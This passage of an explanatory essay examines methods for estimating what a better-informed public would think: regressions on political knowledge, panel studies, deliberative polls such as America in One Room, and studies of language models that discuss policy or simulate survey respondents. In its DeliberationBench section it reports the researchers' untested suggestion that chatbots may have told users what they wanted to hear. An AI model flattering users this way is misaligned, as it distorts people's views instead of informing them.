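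Ahlstrom-Vij stresses that all three models show a shift towards Remain, and suggests averaging them, which gives an effect of a little under five points. Adding any of the three effects to Remain's actual vote share would have put it ahead, though with the smallest effect the result would have been only 50.6% to 49.4%. He reports a p-value of 0.0007 for the link between knowledge and voting Remain in his main model, which implies a margin of error of very roughly three points on that model's 5.1-point effect. If the margin is similar in the model that includes authoritarian attitudes, its 2.5-point effect could easily be due to chance.

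His models also appear to have no interactions between knowledge and people's other characteristics, so they move everyone towards Remain. If knowledge makes some groups keener on leaving, the total will be wrong whenever those groups have more or less to learn than average. Sample size is a practical reason to leave the interactions out. A full set would nearly double the 67 numbers the main model already estimates, and a common rule of thumb, at least ten respondents per number, would then require almost the whole sample.

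A much larger British Election Study survey from 2019 gives an effect of 4.3 points towards Remain with gender, age, income, ethnicity and education held fixed. It is fairly safe to say that better-informed Britons were more likely to vote Remain than other people of the same age, income and education, but much less clear whether information was the reason.

### Knowledge or the people who have it

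The method compares different people, and those who know a lot about politics may also be more curious, more confident or better at abstract reasoning, or have grown up in families that talked about the news. If these differences affect opinions and the model leaves them out, its estimate of the effect of knowledge will include their effects too.

The invented example shows how much this could matter. Group A gained 25 points of support per unit of knowledge. Suppose that learning accounts for only 10 of those points, and the other 15 arise because people in Group A who follow politics were always more favourable. Teaching the rest of the group would then raise its support to 46% instead of 55%. Informed support among all voters would be 50.4%, barely a majority, even though the survey data and the fitted model would be unchanged.

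Cognitive skills probably account for some of the apparent effect of political knowledge on opinions. Cognitive skills in adolescence predict how much people later know about politics, whether or not they go to college. Few political surveys measure these skills, so analysts can rarely tell how much of the apparent effect comes from them. Althaus's own view of being informed makes the effect of knowledge even harder to isolate. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus thinks being informed requires both facts and ways of thinking that people cannot acquire in a weekend of briefings. That is a reasonable criticism of deliberative polls, but it also means that setting someone's knowledge score to the maximum changes how they think as well as which facts they know.

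The statistical test that Bartels used to detect information effects is also too easy to pass. The number of adults in a respondent's household has little to do with choosing a president, but when it replaces knowledge in the model, it and its interactions significantly improve the fit in three of the five elections from 1992 to 2008. The model includes so many interactions that almost any variable will fit some pattern in the votes.

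The philosopher David Estlund raised a general version of this worry, that unknown factors correlated with education might bias the result. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a critic should name the missing factor so that analysts can add it to the model. If the critic cannot name one, he argues, the mere possibility of bias is not a good objection, because no electoral system can rule out bias either. Ballots can also misrepresent the public for reasons nobody has noticed. He is right that certainty is too much to ask. However, three questions about crime and tradition halved his own estimate, so other traits missing from the survey would probably change it too.

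The political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced by Althaus's results partly because of what they imply about economic policy, in an argument the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. Althaus estimates that an informed public would support free markets more and government services less, yet would also be more willing to be taxed. Information would move opinion on redistribution to the right, and would move the poor furthest, so the classes would disagree less than they do now. Erikson remarks that this is "far from the vision of liberal reformers".

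Caplan, whose own estimates resemble Althaus's, reads this as assuming that most political scientists are so left-wing that they will take the result as a sign of error, though he is not sure whether Erikson sees it that way himself. If that is the argument, it is a poor one, because an unwelcome estimate can still be correct. But the shrinking class divide is suspicious for another reason. Few poor people get top scores on a political quiz, and many of those who do may be unusual in other ways, such as having had a middle-class upbringing. The model would then predict that other poor people, once informed, would think like people raised in the middle class. The estimated gap between the classes would shrink even if learning about politics changed no one's opinions.

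### Following the same voters over time

Researchers can check these estimates by comparing them with the results of a deliberative poll, as Patrick Sturgis has done, or by following voters as they learn. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used surveys in which the same people were interviewed more than once. For each voter whose level of knowledge changed between interviews, he looked for a similar voter whose knowledge stayed the same, and compared how the two voters' voting intentions had changed since the first interview.

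Sekhon required the two voters to have the same party identity and previous vote. To match them on everything else, he used a propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a person's knowledge would change, given all their answers in the first interview. Pairing people with similar scores makes the two groups alike on average, and it let him balance several hundred variables, a big improvement on controlling for a dozen or so demographic traits. A trait that the first interview missed could still bias the comparison, but only if it affects how a person's vote changes during the campaign.

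In the United States in September, voters whose knowledge had changed differed from the voters they were matched with, but by election day there was no significant difference. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until election day. Sekhon's explanation is that parties, interest groups and campaigns in established democracies give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as better-informed voters do, and that these institutions are weaker in newer democracies.

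This is fairly strong evidence that learning more during a campaign does little to change how Americans vote. It is less informative about knowledge that people build up over decades, since few voters go from knowing almost nothing to knowing a great deal within one campaign. Measures of knowledge are noisy, so some voters who seemed to learn probably did not, which would make a real effect look smaller. But the same measures were good enough to detect a difference in September. The result is also hard to apply to policy opinions, since many policy questions offer voters far fewer cues than a presidential campaign does.

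Sekhon reanalysed Bartels's data too. The information effects disappeared when he used a method that gives less weight to voters whose choices the model predicts very badly. They also disappeared in an ordinary analysis once he added party identity, ideology and interaction terms. Bartels could reply to the second result that knowledge affects votes partly by changing people's party and ideology, so holding these fixed removes some of the effect he wanted to measure. The first result is more of a problem, because it suggests that the effects depend on a minority of voters whom his model describes poorly. Sekhon does not think either reanalysis is the right approach. He thinks a single survey can hardly ever show which of a person's traits came before their knowledge and which came after.

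He also doubts that anyone can estimate who would have won an election if the whole electorate had been well informed. His method can compare a voter with a similar voter who learned more. But if everyone learned more, candidates, parties and the news media would behave differently, and the voter would be choosing in a different campaign. Ahlstrom-Vij similarly points out that existing simulations take the parties and their platforms as given, even though a more informed public would get different ones over time.

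This is a serious problem for a claim about who would have won, but it matters less for informed preferences about a particular policy. Whether Jane would think the aid budget too large if she knew its size doesn't depend on what the parties would do in a better-informed country.

### What the quiz measures

Gilens's work suggests that a person can answer every question on a civics quiz correctly and still not know the facts that matter for a policy. Even a public made up entirely of college graduates would put foreign aid at ten or more times its true share of the budget, so an estimate of what everyone would say with a graduate's general knowledge would still contain most of that error. For the same reason, a voter who answered all four of Ahlstrom-Vij's questions correctly may have known little about how the EU works.

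Ahlstrom-Vij defends the quizzes as signs of wider knowledge, since someone who can name several foreign leaders probably did not learn the names in isolation. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, and that scores on a five-question quiz agree well with interviewers' ratings of respondents' knowledge. The measures are also fairly consistent, with Sekhon citing reliability figures of 0.78 for interviewers' ratings and 0.89 for a 27-question quiz, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. The remaining error tends to make the link between knowledge and opinion look weaker than it is, so the method may understate some effects while it overstates others.

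This is a good case for using quizzes to rank people by their general political knowledge, but it doesn't show that the top scorers know the relevant facts about any given policy.

Ahlstrom-Vij also points out that Althaus found larger information effects among groups that tend to know less, such as poor people and those who did not finish high school. This is weaker support than it seems, because people with low scores are further from the maximum. The model will therefore usually change their estimated opinions more, whatever the quiz measures, and a vocabulary test would probably give the same pattern.

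Quiz questions don't test knowledge that comes from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the model holds income and race fixed, so it adds political knowledge to what people have learned from their own lives. This works if the well-informed poor people in the survey have had the same experiences as other poor people, but as with Erikson's puzzle about class, that is not safe to assume.

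### Party cues among the well informed

Well-informed people may hold their opinions because they have learned what their party thinks. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued at length about whether to privatise part of Social Security, the US public pension system. By election day, people's views on privatisation were closely related to their choice of candidate. Bartels describes research by Gabriel Lenz which found that few voters had changed candidate because of the issue. Instead, people who learned where the candidates stood mostly adopted the position of the one they already supported. A regression would treat these voters' views on pensions as more informed than those of people who had missed the debate, even though they may have learned only which side their candidate was on.

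Party loyalty can also mislead people about facts. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Clinton, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels reports that such errors are often most common among people who do well on general questions about politics. For opinions that depend on these facts, setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum could move the public further from its informed preference.

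Ahlstrom-Vij views party cues more favourably, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller found that informed people are better at telling which messages come from politicians who share their values, and at rejecting the rest. On this view, relying on party cues is a sensible division of labour in which specialists study subjects such as pensions and citizens rely on the specialists whose basic commitments they share. Uninformed voters who learned more would do the same, and their opinions would better fit their own values. An informed public would therefore be more polarised along party lines. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts this, and says the aim is to find out what people would think if they knew more, including where they would disagree.

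How well this defence works depends on whether the specialists are right. If a party's experts understand pensions and its supporters share their goals, supporters can reach an informed preference with little effort by copying the party's position. If the party is mistaken about inflation, or has taken its position to please a donor, its best-informed supporters will be the first to adopt that position. A regression cannot distinguish these cases because the survey answers look the same in both. Controlling for party identity, as Althaus did, does not help, because the model then predicts that each uninformed Republican would come to agree with informed ones. The problem should be smaller on questions where the parties have not taken clear positions.

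## Studies that inform real people and ask them again

Regression estimates compare well-informed people with badly informed ones, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people information and seeing whether their opinions change. The information can range from a single sentence to a weekend with experts, and lately language models have also provided it.

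### Telling people a fact

Gilens did this in his 2001 study. He first compared survey respondents who knew a particular fact about a policy with respondents who did not. Then, in an experiment, he told some randomly chosen respondents that crime had been falling for several years, or that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar the government spent. Those told about crime were less likely than other respondents to want more spending on prisons, and those told about aid were less likely to want it cut. Because he chose them at random, the groups should have been alike on average in education, curiosity and everything else, so the facts probably caused the difference. Each person also gave an opinion only once, so nobody had to revise an answer in front of the interviewer, whereas people in KFF's poll did.

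Gilens found that people with the most general political knowledge changed their views the most after learning such facts, perhaps because they could see more easily what a new fact implied for a policy. This adds to the doubts about the regression method, since even the top scorers on its quizzes would apparently think differently if they knew the facts about the policy.

More knowledge does not always move opinion in the same direction, even within one subject. In *Attitudes to biotechnology*, Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005) measured Britons' knowledge of general science and of modern genetics, then used the regression method to estimate what a better-informed public would think of various genetic technologies. The effect of knowledge depended on the technology and on the respondent's social position.

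Votes seem harder to change than opinions about a policy. Metaketa I was a set of seven randomised trials planned for six countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda. Before an election, researchers gave voters nonpartisan information about their politicians' performance. They analysed voters who received good news separately from those who received bad news, so that opposite effects would not cancel out. Thad Dunning and colleagues combined the results in 2019 and found no overall evidence that the information changed how people voted.

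Perhaps these voters had reasons for their choice that the information did not affect, such as party loyalty. In that case, their votes may already have been close to their informed preferences. But people can also ignore, forget or distrust a leaflet or a text message, and the trials are weak evidence of how those people would have voted if they had taken the information in. Gilens and KFF largely avoided this problem by asking about the policy right after stating the fact.

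### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll gives people much more information and more time to absorb it. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run more than 150 of these polls. One of the best documented is America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

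1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a nationally representative panel.
2. Before seeing any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.
3. The organisers gave them a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it for accuracy and balance.
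4. Participants joined randomly assigned groups of about 13. A trained moderator took each group through the arguments without giving an opinion or holding a vote.
5. Each group agreed on questions to ask panels of experts who disagreed with one another. These sessions alternated with the group discussions all weekend. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers.
6. Participants rated the proposals again, on confidential questionnaires.

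A control group of 844 registered voters answered the same questions over roughly the same period but received no briefing and joined no discussions. If news that week had changed everyone's mind, the control group's answers should have changed too.

Opinions often change in deliberative polls. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites Fishkin's finding that, in nine national polls, 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly.

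### What changed in Dallas

All but three of the participants completed the weekend. On some proposals, one party's supporters changed their minds in large numbers:

| Proposal | Party that moved more | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
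| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol people automatically in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

These are among the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply before the weekend. On each of the 26, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other. Some movement towards the middle was likely anyway, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. But the control group's answers hardly changed. Relative to the control group, the parties moved significantly closer together, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals.

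Participants also came to like the other party more. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer, rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, these ratings fell by less than one point. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the increases to the two sides meeting with equal status in the group and a shared task.

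This is good news for anyone worried about partisan hatred, but it makes the results harder to treat as informed preferences. A Republican who now likes Democrats better may soften towards a Democratic proposal without having learned anything about it. But part of the dislike may have come from false beliefs about what Democrats are like, and correcting those beliefs also informs people.

According to Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, the share of people with no more than a high school education was 11 percentage points higher in the control group than among the participants. The control group also had more homeowners and white people, and its policy views were slightly more conservative. Subtracting its changes from those of the participants accounts for differences that stay constant, but it doesn't rule out that people willing to spend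 a weekend arguing about politics are easier to persuade than everyone else. There was little sign of this at the start, when the two groups gave nearly the same answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons for their views.

### Agreement with the regression method

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied the regression method and a deliberative poll to the same respondents. Both methods suggested that knowledge strongly affects individual opinions across a range of policies. Many of these effects cancelled out, so collective opinion changed only modestly on most issues, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates, which Sturgis takes as some support for each.

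The agreement is some evidence for both sets of estimates because the methods have different weaknesses. Differences in curiosity and intelligence can bias a regression, but they are much less of a problem when researchers compare the same people's answers a few days apart. Participants in a deliberative poll may give in to pressure from their group, but a regression involves no group. If either kind of error were large, the two sets of estimates would probably differ more.

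When most shifts in opinion are small, two methods can easily show broad agreement. If both estimate shifts of two or three points on nearly every issue, their estimates will be close even if neither can predict which way opinion would move. A stricter test is whether both estimate large shifts on the same issues and in the same direction. Even when two methods agree broadly across many issues, the estimate for any one issue could be seriously wrong.

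The methods could also share a bias. People who score highest on political quizzes tend to be well educated, as do the people who write briefings and sit on expert panels. Both methods may therefore move the public towards the opinions of educated people, including opinions that do not follow from the facts.

### How much a weekend can teach

A common objection to deliberative polls is that nobody becomes an expert in a weekend. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues measured what people learned at a 2002 poll where 133 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property tax revenue. The organisers asked eight factual questions, such as whether New Haven's population had grown and whether state law allowed towns to share this revenue. The average share of correct answers rose from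 37% before the poll to 59% at the end. That is a large gain for such a short time, but participants still got about four in ten of these fairly basic questions wrong.

Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe the method's goal as narrowing the gap between actual and well-informed opinion. Defenders of the method do not claim that it makes people fully informed. This is a reasonable aim, but it means the second survey cannot show where opinion would settle if people kept learning. Further learning might move opinions in a different direction. For example, someone might come to support a policy after learning that it works, then oppose it after learning what it costs.

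Much of the change in Dallas did not last. In their follow-up study, Fishkin and colleagues combined the 26 polarised proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked participants about them again ten months later:

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
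| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to disappear. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this hardly matters if the purpose is to consult the public, because they want to know what people think just after weighing the arguments, before their memories fade and they return to their usual friends and news sources. This reply is fair if participants changed back because they forgot what they had learned, but it might also be that the mood of the weekend had influenced them and then worn off. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the participants who remembered the most also kept more of their new opinions.

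In October 2020, 60% of the participants planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31% for Donald Trump, compared with 45% and 41% of the control group. Part of this gap existed before the weekend, since the participants were already more liberal and less Republican. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by fitting a model to the control group's voting intentions and using it to predict the participants'. Biden had more support than the model predicted, mostly among participants with moderate policy views.

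They attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and kept learning about politics. If they are right, a weekend can affect votes in a way that the leaflets and messages of Metaketa I did not. These votes are still hard to treat as informed preferences formed in Dallas, because most of the changes in policy views had faded by then.

### Information and discussion

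In a deliberative poll people read, question experts, argue and eat together, and any of these could change their minds. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders) examines a three-day poll held before the 2009 European elections. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. Sanders tested possible explanations including greater knowledge, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform and bias in who took part.

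In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in each small group at a national event, and how well they justified it. People consistently tended to change their opinions when other participants addressed them directly with well-justified arguments. Westwood attributes the changes to this persuasion rather than to people refining their views as they learned more. But a good argument can contain information, so the two are hard to separate by observing conversations.

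The New Haven poll included an experiment that better separated the effects of reading from those of discussion. Everyone received the same briefing before the weekend. Half of the groups then discussed the airport first, and the other half tax sharing. Everyone filled in the survey again before switching topics, when each half had read about both issues but had formally discussed only one.

Discussion made a large difference on tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues measured support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, as opposed to full local control, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who had discussed the issue moved 0.31 towards sharing, while the others hardly moved. Both halves became less keen on expanding the airport's service, by 0.17 among those who had discussed it and 0.09 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither half changed much after that,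 so most of the change on the airport probably came from reading the briefing and talking to friends and family before the weekend.

Farrar and colleagues suggest that formal discussion adds less when people have already heard the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about expanding the airport but mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

In their paper on Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues defend combining information with discussion. They argue that information alone produces little or no change, and cite the New Haven experiment as evidence. The experiment's result on tax sharing supports them, but its result on the airport and KFF's poll on foreign aid do not. Information alone is probably enough when an opinion depends on one badly mistaken number, but few opinions about immigration or health care do.

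They also say they want to know what people would think under good conditions for considering an issue, including hearing from people who disagree. Discussion clearly belongs in a study of considered judgement, but an estimate of informed preferences should include it only to the extent that it informs people.

Some of the discussion in Dallas did inform people, in ways that a briefing could not. Every participant was a registered voter, so the sample included no undocumented immigrants, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion. A story about a cousin's deportation, like a briefing about a famine, may change what people care about as well as what they know, and a before-and-after survey measures both effects together.

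### Who writes the briefing

Someone also has to choose the proposals, write the briefing and invite the experts. Defenders point out that people with opposing views check the materials, and that participants can challenge the experts. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants from each party strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the results did not all favour one party.

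These safeguards should catch most partisan bias. They are less likely to catch an assumption that both parties share, or the omission of a promising option that neither supports. Giving each side equal space can also mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one side. A modeller who writes a briefing for simulated citizens faces the same choices about what to include and how much space to give each side. Simulated citizens also cannot question a panel of experts unless the modeller provides one.

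### Conversations with language models

Language models can now explain policies to people at very little cost and answer their questions individually. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a model changes people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including parts of the Dallas event. Six of the 12 topics were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the other six, about how chatbots should behave, came from a forum organised with Meta.

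The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked to a language model, and then rated them again. The six models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone or to present both sides. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between six and seven messages.

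About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On the 0-to-10 scale, the average person's answers changed by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages ignore direction, and people answer somewhat inconsistently whenever they are asked the same question twice, so the conversations themselves probably had a smaller effect.

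Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the conversations probably caused it. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

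This is encouraging, but a significant relationship does not mean the changes were the same size. If a model always moved people a fifth as far as a deliberative poll did, the two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated. That might be enough to check whether a model pushes its users in a strange direction, but it would not be enough to estimate what share of an informed public would support a policy.

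On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but barely changed after the conversations. Average opinion can change by the same amount even when the parties move differently. Suppose two equally large parties start with average ratings of 4 and 8. Deliberation moves the first party to 5 and leaves the other at 8, while conversations with a model raise both by half a point. Average opinion rises by half a point either way, but the gap shrinks to 3 after deliberation and stays at 4 after the conversations. An estimate of what informed Republicans would think could therefore be wrong even if the estimate for the whole public is right.

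Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, something people from the other party are less likely to do. They did not test this explanation.

They built their benchmark on the assumption that a deliberative poll is the right standard for judging a model's influence. They argue that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to learn about them, and that participants in these polls mostly change their minds for reasons they accept. But they acknowledge that no briefing is completely free of bias and that the ideal behind deliberative polls comes from Western liberal democracy. They also left out immigration, the issue on which opinion moved furthest in Dallas, because the relevant facts had changed since 2019.

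A model could also inform people better than a deliberative poll did, and then a mismatch would count in its favour. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one by one. In Dallas, Democrats turned against the savings bonds, partly because they worried about the national debt. If conversations with a model raised support for the bonds, someone would have to find out whether the model had played down the cost or the discussions in Dallas had exaggerated it.

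## How well language models predict opinions people already hold

An informed preference starts from the person's present one, so a model that is wrong about present opinions will usually be wrong about informed ones too. Suppose 60% of a group want to cut foreign aid, and half of them would change their minds on learning how little it costs. Support for cuts would fall to 30%, an information effect of 30 points. If a language model correctly predicts that half would change their minds, but wrongly estimates that 90% of the group want cuts now, it will put informed support at 45% and the effect at 45 points.

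A researcher who has a poll can start from its real answers instead. But much of the appeal of simulated citizens is that they can answer for people nobody has surveyed, or answer questions nobody has asked.

### Four ways to build a simulated citizen

The simplest method is to give the model only a demographic profile. Replacing survey respondents with many citizens simulated this way is called silicon sampling. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 by showing that GPT-3, given such profiles, reproduced patterns in American political surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the criticism that soon followed. James Bisbee and colleagues found that the simulated answers varied too little, and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the answers depended on the order and labelling of the options.

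A survey history contains much more about the person. The model receives hundreds of someone's real answers and predicts their answers to other questions, an arrangement often called a digital twin. One widely used dataset, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that it includes 19 personality tests, 11 cognitive measures and 10 tests of economic preferences for each person.

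In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. A language model then received each person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, with an instruction to imitate that person.

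Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on survey answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how particular groups answered them. Training on this data cut the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data.

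### What it means to predict a public's opinion

Predicting the average opinion, the amount of disagreement, and each person's answer are different goals, and they can conflict. Suppose 70 of 100 people with identical profiles support a policy. A model that predicts support for all 100 is right about 70 people, but it overestimates the group's support at 100% and shows no disagreement. A model that randomly labels 70 of them as supporters gets the group's support and disagreement exactly right, but on average it is right about only 58 people (49 supporters and 9 opponents).

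No method can reliably do better than 70 using only this profile. The researcher therefore has to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistic picture of the group. An estimate for a whole country needs the realistic picture, while a system that votes on someone's behalf needs the best guess about that person.

### Averages

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a 2026 working paper by Shor, Kennedy and Austin, tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The models answered as if they were each respondent, and the researchers added up the answers. The best models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, had a median error of 6.5 percentage points in the share supporting a policy. Some small models were typically off by more than 20 points. Even good models sometimes missed badly, Grok by as much as 38 points and GPT-5 mini by as much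 as 61.

The average information effect that Althaus found for the American public as a whole was also 6.5 points. An error of that size in the starting point could hide a typical effect or make one appear where none exists.

Errors were larger within each party than for the whole public. Claude 3 Haiku's median error was 8 points nationally, but 12 for Democrats, 16 for independents and 24 for Republicans. Mistakes about different groups partly cancel out in the national estimate, so an accurate national estimate is weak evidence that a model predicts each party's opinions well. All the models did worse on Republicans than on Democrats. The models' political leanings may be part of the reason, but the paper also finds that the models rely heavily on stereotypes of what each party believes.

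Asking a model how a group's opinions are distributed may work better than having it simulate individuals. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o mini and 84 policy issues. The study divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, and took the true answers from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 people. In one version, the model played a member of the group 20 times. In the other, it estimated what share of the group would give each answer. Asking for the shares directly gave a more accurate average in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of group and issue, and reduced the error by an average of about a tenth of the answer scale.

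The errors from the direct question were also fairly predictable. A regression that used only the question's text, the group and the prompt format explained about half of the variation in overall error on questions it had not seen. A pollster could use such predictions to decide where to survey real people. For the simulated individuals, the same approach explained none of the variation. With either method, the language model may have seen summaries of the survey, which came out before its training data ended, though Gong and colleagues think this is unlikely.

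Outside the United States, accuracy depends a lot on the country. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% of others were. Four models predicted this perceived share for each country. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 4.6 points on average, about the same as an ordinary regression (4.8 points). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 13 and 15 points. All four did worse in poorer countries and where fewer people use the internet.

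Claude had a good deal of help because the prompt included each country's actual willingness to pay from the survey. When it had only the country's name, its error was 7.6 points. The task was also unusual because Claude was predicting what people believe about others rather than their own views. Such predictions are still useful for estimating informed preferences. Underestimating other people's support is a factual mistake, and a model that can predict where it is largest can show where information might change the most minds.

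### Disagreement within groups

Simulated publics disagree too little, and their opinions divide too neatly by group. In the study by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often gave the same answer all 20 times when it played a member of a group, while real members of the group were much more divided.

Chen and colleagues measured how much group membership explains the variation in people's real answers and in the answers models simulate for them. They tested two Claude models and two Llama models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. On confidence in banks, for example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers but up to 67% in the simulated ones. The larger models stereotyped groups at least as much as the smallest one did.

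Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same problem with much more detailed profiles. They simulated each of 14,000 people in 28 European countries from a profile that included the person's values, and asked each simulated person 15 attitude questions. The profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. They produced 2.4 times as much variation in the answers simulated by GPT-5 mini, and 3.2 times as much in those simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

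Real people with the same profile differ because of things the profile leaves out, such as a bad experience with a bank. Running the model repeatedly does not recover these differences. In the European study, it produced only 12% as much variation as real people show around the typical answer for their profile. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also found that giving the simulated members of a party stable differences from one another helps, but making their answers noisier does not.

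Lack of variety matters for information effects because a fact mostly changes the minds of people who were close to changing them anyway. If a model gives every simulated conservative the same opinion for the same reason, a briefing is likely to move all of them or none. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographic profiles exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments on people. Adding interviews and survey answers removed about 46% of the exaggeration (plausible range 27% to 73%) and roughly half of most other distortions they measured, including the lack of variety. Even with this added information, an effect estimated from simulated citizens may be too large.

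### Individual answers

Park and colleagues provide the best comparison of the building methods because they used the same people and questions for all of them. In the current version of their study, Claude Opus 5.5 had to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without seeing those answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers correct |
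|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Survey history | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Survey history and interview | 72.8% |
| Survey history and interview, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given a person's demographic profile, a strong recent model predicted their answers barely better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. This is probably mostly because the profile contains too little information about the person, since the same model did far better when given more. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing models with a simple table of the most common answer among real people with each set of demographics. No model beat the best of their simple baselines on American attitudes, and the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate on values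 across countries.

Profiles are more useful for issues that divide the parties. In the study by Shor and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku correctly predicted 72% of individual answers. Always choosing the majority position would have been right about 57% of the time, judging by the error reductions they report. The questions covered issues such as abortion, guns and immigration, where knowing someone's party and ideology helps a lot in predicting their answers.

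The fine-tuned model in the table, a smaller one called Qwen3.5-27B, learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. An ordinary machine-learning method that used only survey data, including those answers, reached 72.6%. To train either one to predict informed preferences this way, a researcher would need answers from people who had already become informed.

Studies of digital twins often report accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their answers, which can make the results look better than they are. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for Twin-2K-500, or about 88% of people's consistency when they answered again. By the same measure, always choosing the most common answer in Park and colleagues' study would score 75%.

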